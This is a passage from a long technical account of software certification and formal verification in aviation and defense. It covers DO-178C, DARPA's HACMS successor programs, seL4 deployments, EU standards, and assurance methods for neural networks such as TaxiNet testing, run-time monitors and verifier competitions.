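Under 00-55 a supplier had to prove its software correct and still test it thoroughly. The SHOLIS project spent 25% of its effort on unit testing, and Amey thinks its results support dropping comprehensive unit tests on similar projects. In civil aviation, a supplement to DO-178C called DO-333 lets a manufacturer leave out some otherwise required tests if it proves that a function meets its requirements, and the savings can cover the cost of the proof.

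The formal method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The manufacturer must justify every assumption. Because the manufacturer no longer measures which code the tests run, it must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unexplained code. It must also show that what it proved about the source code still holds after compilation. Some tests on the real hardware are still required, because proofs usually assume that the hardware works correctly.

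Airbus did much of this before DO-333 existed. On parts of the A380's software, its engineers proved that C functions met their specifications and skipped the corresponding unit tests. Airbus also used Astrée, a French static analyzer that can prove the absence of run-time errors. In 2003 Astrée proved this automatically for the A340's main flight control software, 132,000 lines of C, in an hour and twenty minutes on an ordinary PC. That program was nearly five times as long as SHOLIS, for which engineers had to finish many of the proofs by hand. But Astrée was built for programs of this kind, and its result does not show whether the software flies the aircraft correctly.

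Even with this incentive, a customer may be wary of giving a regulator evidence that is too strong. Before Britain's air traffic control company, NATS, ordered a new system called iFACTS, someone at a meeting Thomas attended objected to giving the regulator formal proofs, because the regulator might then always expect them. NATS went ahead, and the developer delivered iFACTS using Z and SPARK.

### What certification has achieved

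John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, has argued that the process works well for code, and that the serious software problems that remain in airliners come mainly from faulty requirements, which the programs implement correctly.

The spoiler logic above is a good example. In September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway with a tailwind. Its right wheels touched down about nine seconds before its left, and the wheels slid on the water without spinning up. The spoilers stayed down, which is the expected result in test 2 of the table, so an MC/DC test for this situation would have counted the behavior as correct. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions, but they also cited the design of the braking systems.

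The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, had a similar cause on a much larger scale. A function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing's specification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor at a time and to activate repeatedly. Its safety assessment also assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct a malfunction. Better testing of the code against that specification would not have helped. The safety assessment also determines how much rigor the software needs, so an error there can weaken every later step.

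Military aviation has had other kinds of failures. In 2015 an Airbus A400M transport crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four people, after someone accidentally erased calibration data for three of its four engines while installing software.

Avionics code still has an impressive record. Airliners worldwide fly very roughly 50 million hours a year, or more than 1.5 billion hours since DO-178B appeared in 1992. If faulty code caused no fatal crashes in that time, the 3/n bound on the rate of such crashes is about two per billion hours, averaged over the whole fleet. No test program could have produced this evidence, which came only after the aircraft had entered service. But it doesn't show that DO-178 is responsible for the record, because airliners also have backup systems, trained pilots, cautious designers, and investigators who study every crash. Certification probably helps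 most by making every manufacturer pay for this care, so none can undercut the others by skipping it.

### Software that learns

DO-178C is poorly suited to learned components, whose behavior comes from training on data. Engineers can't trace an individual number in a neural network back to a requirement. Structural coverage also becomes much less informative, because the code that runs a network mainly repeats multiplications and additions. A handful of tests may exercise all of that code and reveal almost nothing about what the network has learned.

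In 2019 the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint effort to fill this gap. Their standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft at the start of 2026, several years behind the original plan. It covers only models that engineers train on the ground and then freeze, so it excludes systems that keep learning in flight. It adds objectives for the training data and for describing the conditions in which the model will operate. A developer must show that the data represent those conditions well enough, which is hard for rare events like the one the Qantas A330's software failed to handle. Designers can reduce their dependence on the model by adding a run-time monitor, as researchers did with learned taxiing software in DARPA's Assured Autonomy program.

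## From HACMS to fielded military systems

The managers of HACMS hoped that military tenders would start to require proofs, and that suppliers would then carry their new skills into civilian products. More than nine years after the program ended, roughly the reverse has happened, and civilian companies are ahead. Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace writes in an abstract for the CAV workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026) that big technology companies use formal methods at scale while barriers remain in defense and aerospace. Forrest Shull, the Pentagon's principal director for advanced computing and software, reports in *Provable Security* (2026) that the department is trying to attract people who have made formal methods work commercially, so that they can advise government programs.

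### Three research programs

DARPA followed HACMS with more research contracts, including some under CASE (Cyber Assured Systems Engineering), which dealt with design. Richards (2021), in *Formal Methods for Systems*, argued that testing can't verify that a system will withstand attack. CASE therefore built tools that let engineers treat resilience as an explicit design property, alongside reliability and safety, and find conflicts among them early enough to avoid an expensive redesign.

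ARCOS (Automated Rapid Certification of Software) produced tools that generate the evidence officials need before they approve software and arrange it into assurance cases, which resemble Britain's safety cases. One company, GrammaTech, received $7.6 million over four years to cover software with components that exist only in compiled form, according to Wash100's *DARPA Awards GrammaTech $7.6M for Safety and Certification Research*. Faster certification was a sensible goal because slow evaluation had badly damaged the Orange Book scheme.

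DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month program, Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems, to make formal methods usable by developers who aren't specialists, with little disruption to how they already work. DARPA also pays for a red team and a separate research center to measure the results. Their findings would be better evidence than the contractors' own accounts, which are the source for most of what follows.

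One PROVERS team, led by Collins, includes Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind seL4. The group's *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* says the work builds on the HACMS aircraft project and on CASE. DARPA has kept this expertise alive, which has some value, but a company that moves from one DARPA contract to the next hasn't shown that anyone else will pay for it.

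### BAE's engineers try the tools

Defense and Munitions reports that BAE Systems won a $6 million PROVERS contract. The engineers involved maintain a suite of electronic warfare applications in C++. They were good programmers with no training in formal methods, so BAE's part of the program is a better test of whether the methods can spread.

The engineers had little interest in tools that required learning a new annotation language. Li, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)*, tried a few such tools anyway to see how much work they took. One needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. Much of the annotation was there to prove that the loop would end, which is obvious from reading it. There was also little to verify the code against, because BAE's documented requirements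 described the system as a whole and none translated directly into a contract for a single function.

The engineers preferred static analyzers, which run on the code as it is. Together the analyzers produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them in library code. At one minute each, checking the other 120,000 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one engineer's time. The tools also gave different results. On a short decoding program with several known memory errors, Infer gave no warnings, ESBMC gave one and the Clang analyzer gave three. IKOS gave 17 but missed a memory leak that Clang had caught.

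Li and colleagues would like tools to write their own annotations, and they would like to be able to assume that library code is correct as long as they state the assumption. AI can probably do much of the annotation, given what agents have already done with xv6. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes an early test in which an AI assistant turned English requirements for an infant incubator into more than 40 contracts.

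### Drone software on seL4

Collins sells RapidEdge, mission software that lets several drones plan and carry out a mission together with little human input. In *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, Cofer (2025) reports that his team ran RapidEdge unmodified in a virtual machine on top of seL4. In a test with a real computer board and simulated aircraft, the software completed a surveillance mission with several drones, which flew as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

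RapidEdge needs more than one processor core to run at full speed, and seL4's support for several cores was still under development. The team therefore put one virtual machine on seL4 and ran two other RapidEdge applications elsewhere in the simulation.

Boeing's engineers took the same first step with the HACMS helicopter, where it added no security on its own. Cofer says it does improve security for RapidEdge, because seL4 now controls everything that enters or leaves the virtual machine and exposes only one interface to attackers. That should help protect other components on the same computer. It does much less to protect the aircraft, because RapidEdge sets the speed and bank angle for the autopilot to follow. An attacker who took over RapidEdge could send bad instructions through the permitted channel. Collins plans to add firewalls and a tool to monitor the software's behavior, which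 would address this risk more directly.

Galois presented a more complete verification at the 2026 seL4 Summit, the annual meeting of the kernel's developers and users. In an abstract published by seL4, the company says it verified an Ethernet driver for a deployed system on a tight schedule and budget. Unverified drivers are one of the largest gaps in seL4's guarantees. The engineers used CN, a tool that matured considerably during PROVERS and that Li and colleagues also tried at BAE. Galois's success suggests that the tools are now good enough for experts on a budget. But Galois specializes in this kind of work, and PROVERS still has to show that the tools are good enough for non-specialists.

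Other projects at the summit included satellite software from the Air Force Research Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a software stack for the Army's robotic vehicles, and a small robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings. The vehicle project had reached the proof-of-concept stage. The satellite developers are building a way to run old flight software in a virtual machine and move it over one application at a time, because they don't expect anyone to switch all at once.

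### The Capstone projects

Shull counts over 20 successful transitions of DARPA's formal methods technology to military acquisition programs. He doesn't define "transition," which could mean anything from a trial of one tool to a weapon in service. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) are less positive in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, describing the past decade's successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services." Mills is the Army's adviser to DARPA's director, so he has no obvious reason to understate the agency's work. One of those successes was a test on an MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, in which attackers who broke into the system couldn't make it do anything its operator hadn't approved.

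DARPA is now trying to widen the use of formal methods through its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, a set of projects on military platforms already in use. DARPA and the armed services fund the projects jointly, and each lasts about 24 months. The projects will measure how much security the tools add and how much time, money and expertise they require. The joint funding is encouraging because a service that spends its own money has a reason to care whether the result is useful.

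The Air Force went first and chose General Atomics' MQ-9 Reaper drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) explains that testing a typical software upgrade on an older weapon can take 12 to 18 months. Formal tools could find problems while engineers are still writing the code and generate some of the evidence officials need to approve it. This argument relies on speed as well as security, and speed is more likely to persuade a program manager with a deadline.

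According to a Defense Department story that MilitarySpot republished, a red team will attack each Capstone system before and after the retrofit. No results from these tests appear to be public yet, which is unsurprising because a 24-month project announced in June 2025 would finish around mid-2027, and Shull's schedule for the Capstones runs to 2028. The Navy, the Army and NASA also have projects with DARPA. The Army is considering a line of acquisitions instead of a single platform.

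The Air Force picked the Reaper partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles than with other systems. That is a reasonable way to start, but a good result on the Reaper will probably make the next retrofit look easier than it will be. Mills and colleagues cite a DARPA estimate that broad use of formal methods could eliminate 80% to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. They don't explain how DARPA arrived at that estimate, and the red-team tests will be the first good opportunity to check it on systems in service.

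### The Accelerator

In June 2025 DARPA also announced a smaller version of the Capstone for defense contractors, the *Resilient Software Systems Accelerator*. It offers seed funding to developers of formal methods tools who team up with a contractor and apply the tools to a military system. Each project lasts 18 months. DARPA (2025) told bidders it expected the program to start in December 2025 and the first red-team assessments around March 2026, so final results are unlikely before mid-2027.

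The Accelerator includes a comparison that HACMS lacked. The government's team will examine each system with both the proposed formal tools and openly available commercial tools, to see how much the formal tools add to current best practice. Contractors can't substitute an earlier red-team report of their own.

The plan for the final assessment is weaker because, according to DARPA, the team will use the same tools again to measure the improvement. After engineers have fixed the problems an analyzer finds, that analyzer will report few problems, so the result will be convincing only if the red team also attacks the system in other ways.

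The Accelerator itself creates little demand. DARPA told bidders that it is not buying products through the program, which aims to spread existing tools rather than improve them. Each team must write a chapter for a best-practices guide and share what it learned about the tools, but the government does not expect to receive proprietary information about the weapon. If the projects go well, other contractors will at least know roughly what verification costs, which they have had to guess until now.

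### What the Pentagon says is in the way

DARPA's leaders describe the technology as finished. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that Fisher called it "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption" at the event where she announced the Accelerator. The agency's deputy director told the same audience that it was the last day of "the cyber-vulnerability era".

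Shull's presentation of May 2026 is more sober. He lists four obstacles:

- Formal methods need specialists and unusual tools, and someone has to coordinate the specialists with the developers.
- Neither government nor industry has enough people with the right skills.
- People wrongly believe that the methods always take too much time and money.
- No clear policy recognizes or rewards their use.

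The third is only partly a misconception. BAE's engineers saw what annotation involved and decided that it took too long. Tahat and colleagues, whose work DARPA funds, list tools that don't scale to real systems, interfaces designed for experts, and a lack of products with commercial licenses and support. Shull says the department still needs to work out how to measure cost-effectiveness against other approaches to security. The department assessed one product in 2025 and found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but his slides give no figures, and contractors can hardly correct their beliefs about cost without published ones.

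More than 80 Pentagon programs now follow a newer software-buying policy that requires them to deliver working software at least once a year, which leaves little time to repair proofs. AI agents that can repair proofs within hours may matter more here than any change in policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has told the Defense Department to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into production. Shull's draft includes five levels of assurance, so that a program can start with light assurance and add rigor as its needs and budget allow.

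| Level | What the contractor would deliver |
| --- | --- |
| L1 | A description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
| L2 | Automated descriptions of every valid input at every interface |
| L3 | A certificate of memory safety, for each module and for the whole system |
| L4 | Models, with proofs of stated properties |
| L5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats |

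These levels have some advantages over the Orange Book's classes. They require specific documents that a contract can name, and they don't force a simple product to add features it doesn't need. The lower levels might also spread as C2 did, because many suppliers could meet them and other customers would benefit. But most vendors stopped at C2 or one class higher, and suppliers might stop at the lower levels here too. L5 demands more than A1 did, and very few companies could deliver it today.

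The levels were not settled when Shull spoke. A week earlier, DARPA (2026) had issued a request for information (DARPA-SN-26-71) on how to achieve graduated levels of resilience suited to a system's mission, cost and life cycle. Shull ended by asking his audience how the government should describe the requirements for a security upgrade, monitor progress and know whether the work had succeeded. Fisher may well be right that the tools are ready, but a contracting officer can't require proofs until someone answers those questions.

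### Whether any tender requires proofs

Some US government buyers asked for A1 computers in the 1980s. It's hard to rule out that some military tender requires proofs today, because many tenders are classified and each program writes its own requirements. But this is probably not normal practice, since Shull complains about missing policy and gives no example of such a tender. *Modernizing Software Verification* (Christianson, 2026), a set of slides from an Air Force software group, describes formal methods as "encouraged" and advises engineers to consider a verified microkernel, but also mentions that seL4 has few drivers.

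The closest thing to a requirement may be a draft guide for bidders on DARPA's own contracts. DARPA's *Request for Information* asks whether the guide would help bidders without expertise in formal methods to write a "Resilient Systems Implementation Plan", and says that the answers will inform future solicitations. If DARPA required such a plan, bidders would have to think about verification before starting work. But DARPA mainly buys research, so the rule wouldn't apply to the much larger budgets that pay for aircraft and ships. Mills and colleagues quote a major general on the Army staff who wants formal methods in the requirements process from the outset. The HACMS managers were hoping that the armed services would write this into their tenders.

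### The deadlock

A panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit discussed why regulators and governments still don't require formal verification. According to the panel's description, published by seL4, companies won't invest in better tools without a market, the market won't grow until authorities require verification, and authorities won't require it until the tools, training and supply of specialists have matured. An official who replaces a familiar requirement with a new one also takes on more responsibility if something goes wrong.

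This circle describes the US military's position well, but each of its links has been broken at least once somewhere. Governments paid for seL4 and most of DARPA's tools without waiting for a market. Technology companies adopted formal methods without a mandate, probably because a company that runs its own cloud service bears the losses when it fails. Britain's 00-55 standard required proofs before most of industry was ready, and the SHOLIS project still met it.

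Martin Dehnel-Wild, who moderated the panel, puts more of the blame on his own field. He writes in his keynote abstract that the remaining obstacles are largely self-inflicted because researchers promised too much, built tools that are painful to use, and stayed in the lab when customers needed support. He is chief scientist of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, so he has an interest in the view that better products can succeed without a mandate. But his complaint about tools fits what BAE's engineers found.

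The two explanations call for different policies. If the main problem is the lack of a mandate, the Pentagon should require L4 or L5 in a few large contracts and accept some delays. If the main problem is poor tools, a mandate now would mostly produce waivers, as the Orange Book's did. For most programs, the evidence from PROVERS favors improving the tools. For small, critical components such as kernels and drivers, specialists can already deliver proofs, and the Pentagon seems to have little to gain by waiting.

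### Britain's NCSC as a customer

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) started looking at seL4 in 2016. In an abstract published by seL4, the NCSC says it first worked out how the kernel's guarantees fit its process for assessing security systems. It then invested in the companies and tools around seL4, and over the past few years it has worked on products and systems built on the kernel, some of which are now in real use.

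The NCSC is therefore an assessor, an investor and a customer at once, a combination of roles that the Orange Book's evaluation center lacked. An assessor that also uses a product quickly learns whether its own requirements make sense. Some skills have also moved from the state to industry, much as the HACMS managers hoped. Dehnel-Wild set up and led the British government's formal methods team before he joined Kry10.

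The abstract doesn't name the products or say how many there are. The market for the highest-security systems is small in any country, so the NCSC can probably keep a few specialist suppliers in business but can't do much to change how ordinary software companies work.

### The EU's standard for operating systems

The EU has far more buying power. Its Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, and will apply in full from December 2027. European standards bodies are writing 41 standards to go with it, including one for operating systems, EN 304 626. A company that follows the relevant standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume its product complies with the law.

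Early drafts of the operating-system standard didn't mention formal verification. June Andronick of Proofcraft explains in her abstract for seL4 that this would have penalized verified products. For example, a company with a full correctness proof would still have had to run a tool that looks for memory errors or use a memory-safe language, even though the proof already rules those errors out. She proposed three additions that let a company use formal verification to establish functional correctness, integrity or confidentiality. The drafters accepted all three, although the standard was not yet final when she wrote the abstract.

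The standard accepts formal verification as one way to reduce a risk, and companies can still choose others, so the change is much weaker than a mandate. It removes a cost for makers of verified products, and later versions of the standard could build on its recognition of proofs. But an unverified operating system that meets the standard by cheaper means gets the same presumption of conformity. Andronick expects the change to help seL4 stand out, which will depend on customers who look beyond legal compliance.

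The act may create more demand for isolation than for proofs themselves. ABB, which makes protection and control systems for power grids and railways, has to supply timely security updates over the long lives of its products, and every update to safety-critical software can require recertification. The company has been evaluating a design in which seL4 separates the certified functions from other software on the same hardware, so that engineers can update that software without affecting the certified functions. This would save ABB money on recertification and give it a commercial reason to care whether the isolation holds.

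## Assured Autonomy: assurance for learned components

In August 2017, four months after HACMS ended, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy. HACMS had protected vehicles whose software was written by people, and the new program was for vehicles that also contain learned components such as neural networks. Its researchers could prove some useful facts about small networks that take a few numbers as input. For networks that interpret camera images, they relied mostly on simulation to find failures and on run-time monitors to limit the damage.

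### Why a trained network is hard to verify

A neural network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats this over several layers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers can verify the code that does this arithmetic, but even if the code is correct, the network can still steer an aircraft off the runway if its parameters are wrong.

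Most networks also have no specification. The max function needed three short conditions, but a specification for "recognize the runway" would have to define which combinations of pixel values show a runway, at any hour and in any weather. Such a definition might make the network unnecessary. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath add in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that networks can have millions of parameters and are sensitive to small changes in their surroundings.

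*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) points out that assuring safety-critical software means showing both that it works and that it has no surprises. DO-178C's traceability and coverage checks can't rule out surprises in a neural network. A later talk, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), lists three places where they can appear: on inputs that fall between the training examples, after small disturbances to familiar inputs, and near the limits of the network's intended operating conditions.

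### Assurance that depends on conditions

*Assured Autonomy* (Neema 2017), the program manager's briefing for bidders, cites a RAND estimate that testing autonomous vehicles only by driving them would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. For much the same reason, aviation regulators don't require a measured failure rate for software. Simulation reduces the number of physical trials, but DARPA (2017) thought it offered very little confidence about rare, severe events.

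The program's goal was "continual assurance", which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as assurance that designers provide provisionally and that the system then monitors and updates in operation. For example, simulation might show that a network reliably finds the centerline of a runway in daylight. Neema calls such a result conditional evidence. A monitor on the aircraft would check whether it is still daylight, and if it isn't, the result would no longer support the safety argument.

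DARPA paid for four kinds of work: verification and simulation tools for designers, monitors and safer learning algorithms, safety cases that software can re-evaluate during operation, and vehicles on which to try everything. Neema illustrated the progress he wanted with these targets:

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions of a system that the tools can verify | 20 | 40 | 100 |
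| Learned components in that system | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitors | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Physical trials needed, compared with 2017 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |

Bidders had to propose similar measures of their own. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), an account of the first phase, describes successful demonstrations but gives no results on these measures.

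### Proving a bound on a small network

Network verifiers usually try to prove that for every input in some range, the output stays within a permitted range. Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, and two internal units:

```
h1 = max(0, x − 0.5)
h2 = max(0, 0.5 − x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose the system is safe as long as y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes ranges of values through the network. Both x − 0.5 and 0.5 − x lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.5, and y lies between 0 and 1. That bound is correct but too loose to prove safety. The true maximum is 0.5, but interval arithmetic misses it because it ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same x and can't both be large.

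Splitting the problem into two cases gives the true maximum. If x is at least 0.5, then h2 is 0 and y = x − 0.5, which is at most 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, then h1 is 0 and y = 0.5 − x, which is also at most 0.5. The two cases cover every input, so the network is safe.

Each unit of this type is either on or off, so verifying a network with n units can require checking up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far more than any computer could check one at a time.

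Verifiers can avoid many splits by using tighter bounds. When z is between −0.5 and 0.5, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 0.5)/2. Substituting z = x − 0.5 gives h1 ≤ x/2, and z = 0.5 − x gives h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.5 without a split. The best current verifiers propagate linear bounds like these through a network on a graphics processor and split only where the bounds are too loose.

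Any verification method will probably be too slow on some networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of networks that encode logic puzzles, in which the output can reach 1 only if some combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that. But four tools solved all 100 puzzles in the set, which had up to 100 variables each, so the worst case is a poor guide to typical difficulty.

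### Testing Boeing's taxiing network

For Assured Autonomy, Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network uses each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. A handwritten controller then steers using those estimates.

Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the runway centerline. This requirement concerns the aircraft's position, which is known exactly in a simulator, so nobody had to define a runway in pixels. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for violations in a flight simulator with VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Because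 the aircraft could start up to 8 meters to one side, they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Boeing didn't at first tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they didn't know in advance where the gaps in the training data were.

TaxiNet passed only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. It did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off about 1,450 meters down the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It performed poorly on clear afternoons too, even though the images were bright and sharp. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results disappeared. When they gave the controller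 the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed all the runs that had failed, so the network's estimates had caused every failure.

The team retrained the network on new images that covered a wide range of conditions.

| Version | Runs passed | Runs that left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
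| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

The new training sets were the same size as Boeing's, so the improvement came from better variety rather than more data. Retraining removed the problems with light and clouds. But the version with extra intersection images still strayed several meters at the intersection, and it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, a network that had passed 82% of its runs passed only 73% after intersection images were added to its training set and it was trained further. Retraining can change a network's behavior anywhere, while a programmer can often fix one branch of a program without touching the others, so each new version of a network needs the full set of tests again.

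Fremont and colleagues say that failing 14% of runs is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy. By the 3/n rule, even 4,000 runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,300 runs, and only for conditions like those in the simulator.

### Monitoring the taxiing network

A team led by Collins Aerospace assumed that the network might be defective and tried to keep the aircraft safe anyway. It added run-time monitors to Boeing's taxiing system to estimate the aircraft's position without using the network. One uses GPS, one finds the centerline with conventional image processing, and one adds up the accelerations that inertial sensors measure. A selector normally uses GPS, switches to image processing if GPS fails or becomes less accurate, and uses the inertial estimate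 if neither is available.

A contingency manager then predicts where the aircraft would come to a stop and selects one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, which helps the system determine when to return to normal speed.

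To simulate a defect, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. It did the same for a network trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. Cofer presents these as individual examples, without a success rate like the one Fremont and colleagues measured over thousands of runs. The examples show that the monitor can catch a bad network, but not how often it would miss one.

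The team applied formal methods to the monitoring system, though it couldn't apply them to the network. It generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and checked the overall design with AGREE and Resolute, two tools from HACMS. The design follows a 2017 industry standard for drones that contain complex functions. The standard's developers hope the FAA will eventually let manufacturers update such a function without recertifying the whole vehicle. That would give manufacturers a commercial reason to build good monitors.

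Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a safe fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They could in this case, because GPS measures position without looking at the runway, and an aircraft on the ground can simply stop. But the network is most useful when GPS is poor, which is also when the monitor must rely on weaker estimates. For a network that picks out people or vehicles in a camera image, no simple sensor supplies the right answer.

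Boeing also tried assurance tools from Berkeley, Collins and the company SGT on a small test aircraft. According to DARPA, the aircraft detected an obstacle while taxiing and went around it. When something obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could continue safely.

### Avoiding other aircraft

In the second phase, Boeing supplied a network that plans a path around another aircraft. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a network with two layers of 256 units, trained on about a million simulated encounters. In 98% of more than 10,000 simulations, the network avoided the conflict and returned the aircraft to its route. In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably inevitable. The team demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in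 Washington State in 2021, but concluded that it also needed a safety monitor.

This network was much easier to analyze than TaxiNet because its input is eight numbers, such as the speed and heading of each aircraft, instead of an image. Engineers can write exact requirements for those numbers. Researchers at Collins and Boeing used a verifier called Marabou to establish that the aircraft always turns away from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. They also found that it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, and Cofer lists this as unintended behavior.

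The monitor's job was also simpler, because checking a proposed path takes only some geometry and a prediction of where the other aircraft will go, while choosing a good path is hard. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, checked whether the network's plan kept them far enough apart, and could choose a conventional planner's route instead. The Collins team also tested this arrangement with a deliberately defective network. Run-time monitors are most convincing for tasks like route planning, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

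### On land and underwater

HRL Laboratories and the Army tested learned software on a Polaris MRZR off-road vehicle. The software classified laser measurements as ground or obstacles so the vehicle could steer around them. HRL combined computer-checked proofs about a mathematical model of the system with a monitor that measures how far the real vehicle departs from the model. This is a sensible way to handle a proof's assumptions, though the monitor can detect a departure only after it has begun.

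Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor without a map. In *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe Vanderbilt's aim as a single design process that continues into operation, with a safety argument that changes as the vehicle works. DARPA reports that the learned software completed in one mission what would normally take several, which is good evidence that the software is useful but little evidence that it is safe.

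### Cost, tools and later use

Neema's briefing contains no budget, so the program's value for money is hard to compare with that of the $18 million HACMS aircraft project. The Assured Autonomy program's most visible products are public tools, including VerifAI and Vanderbilt's design toolkit, ALC. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* says that DARPA released the program's toolbox through an online platform for researchers and also planned to release it through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The charts also list a research community and a competition for network verifiers among the program's results.

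The later uses easiest to find are in research. NASA (2024) adopted the taxiing problem as a test case for its own assurance methods, and He and Schumann assessed a similar camera-based system against European guidance for machine learning in aviation. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies run-time monitoring to landing, adapting a technique that GPS receivers use to detect faulty signals.

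There is no clear evidence that any vehicle in service uses the program's technology. DARPA said in 2020 that important work remained before deployment. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) credits the program with advances in formal methods and monitoring, but says that researchers still need to work out how to fit these methods into ordinary systems engineering. Wigness works at the Army Research Laboratory, so the paper partly reflects the view of a potential customer.

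Cofer proposed in 2023 that aviation authorities start by accepting a limited set of networks. They could accept a network based on ordinary testing if its failure would have only minor effects. They could also accept a simple network for the most critical functions if it takes a few sensor readings as input and its developers can justify the claim that it has no unintended behavior. He did not think vision networks could yet meet the highest assurance levels.

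### How large a network can be verified

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, began in 2020. The Air Force and a later DARPA program help fund its organizers' research. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. In 2026, 13 tools competed on networks that ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. A tool settles a case by proving the property or finding an input that violates it, and the 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track.

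| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Cases that α,β-CROWN settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

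Verification of small networks has become much faster. Verifying the ACAS Xu properties originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all of them within a limit of about two minutes each, often in a few seconds.

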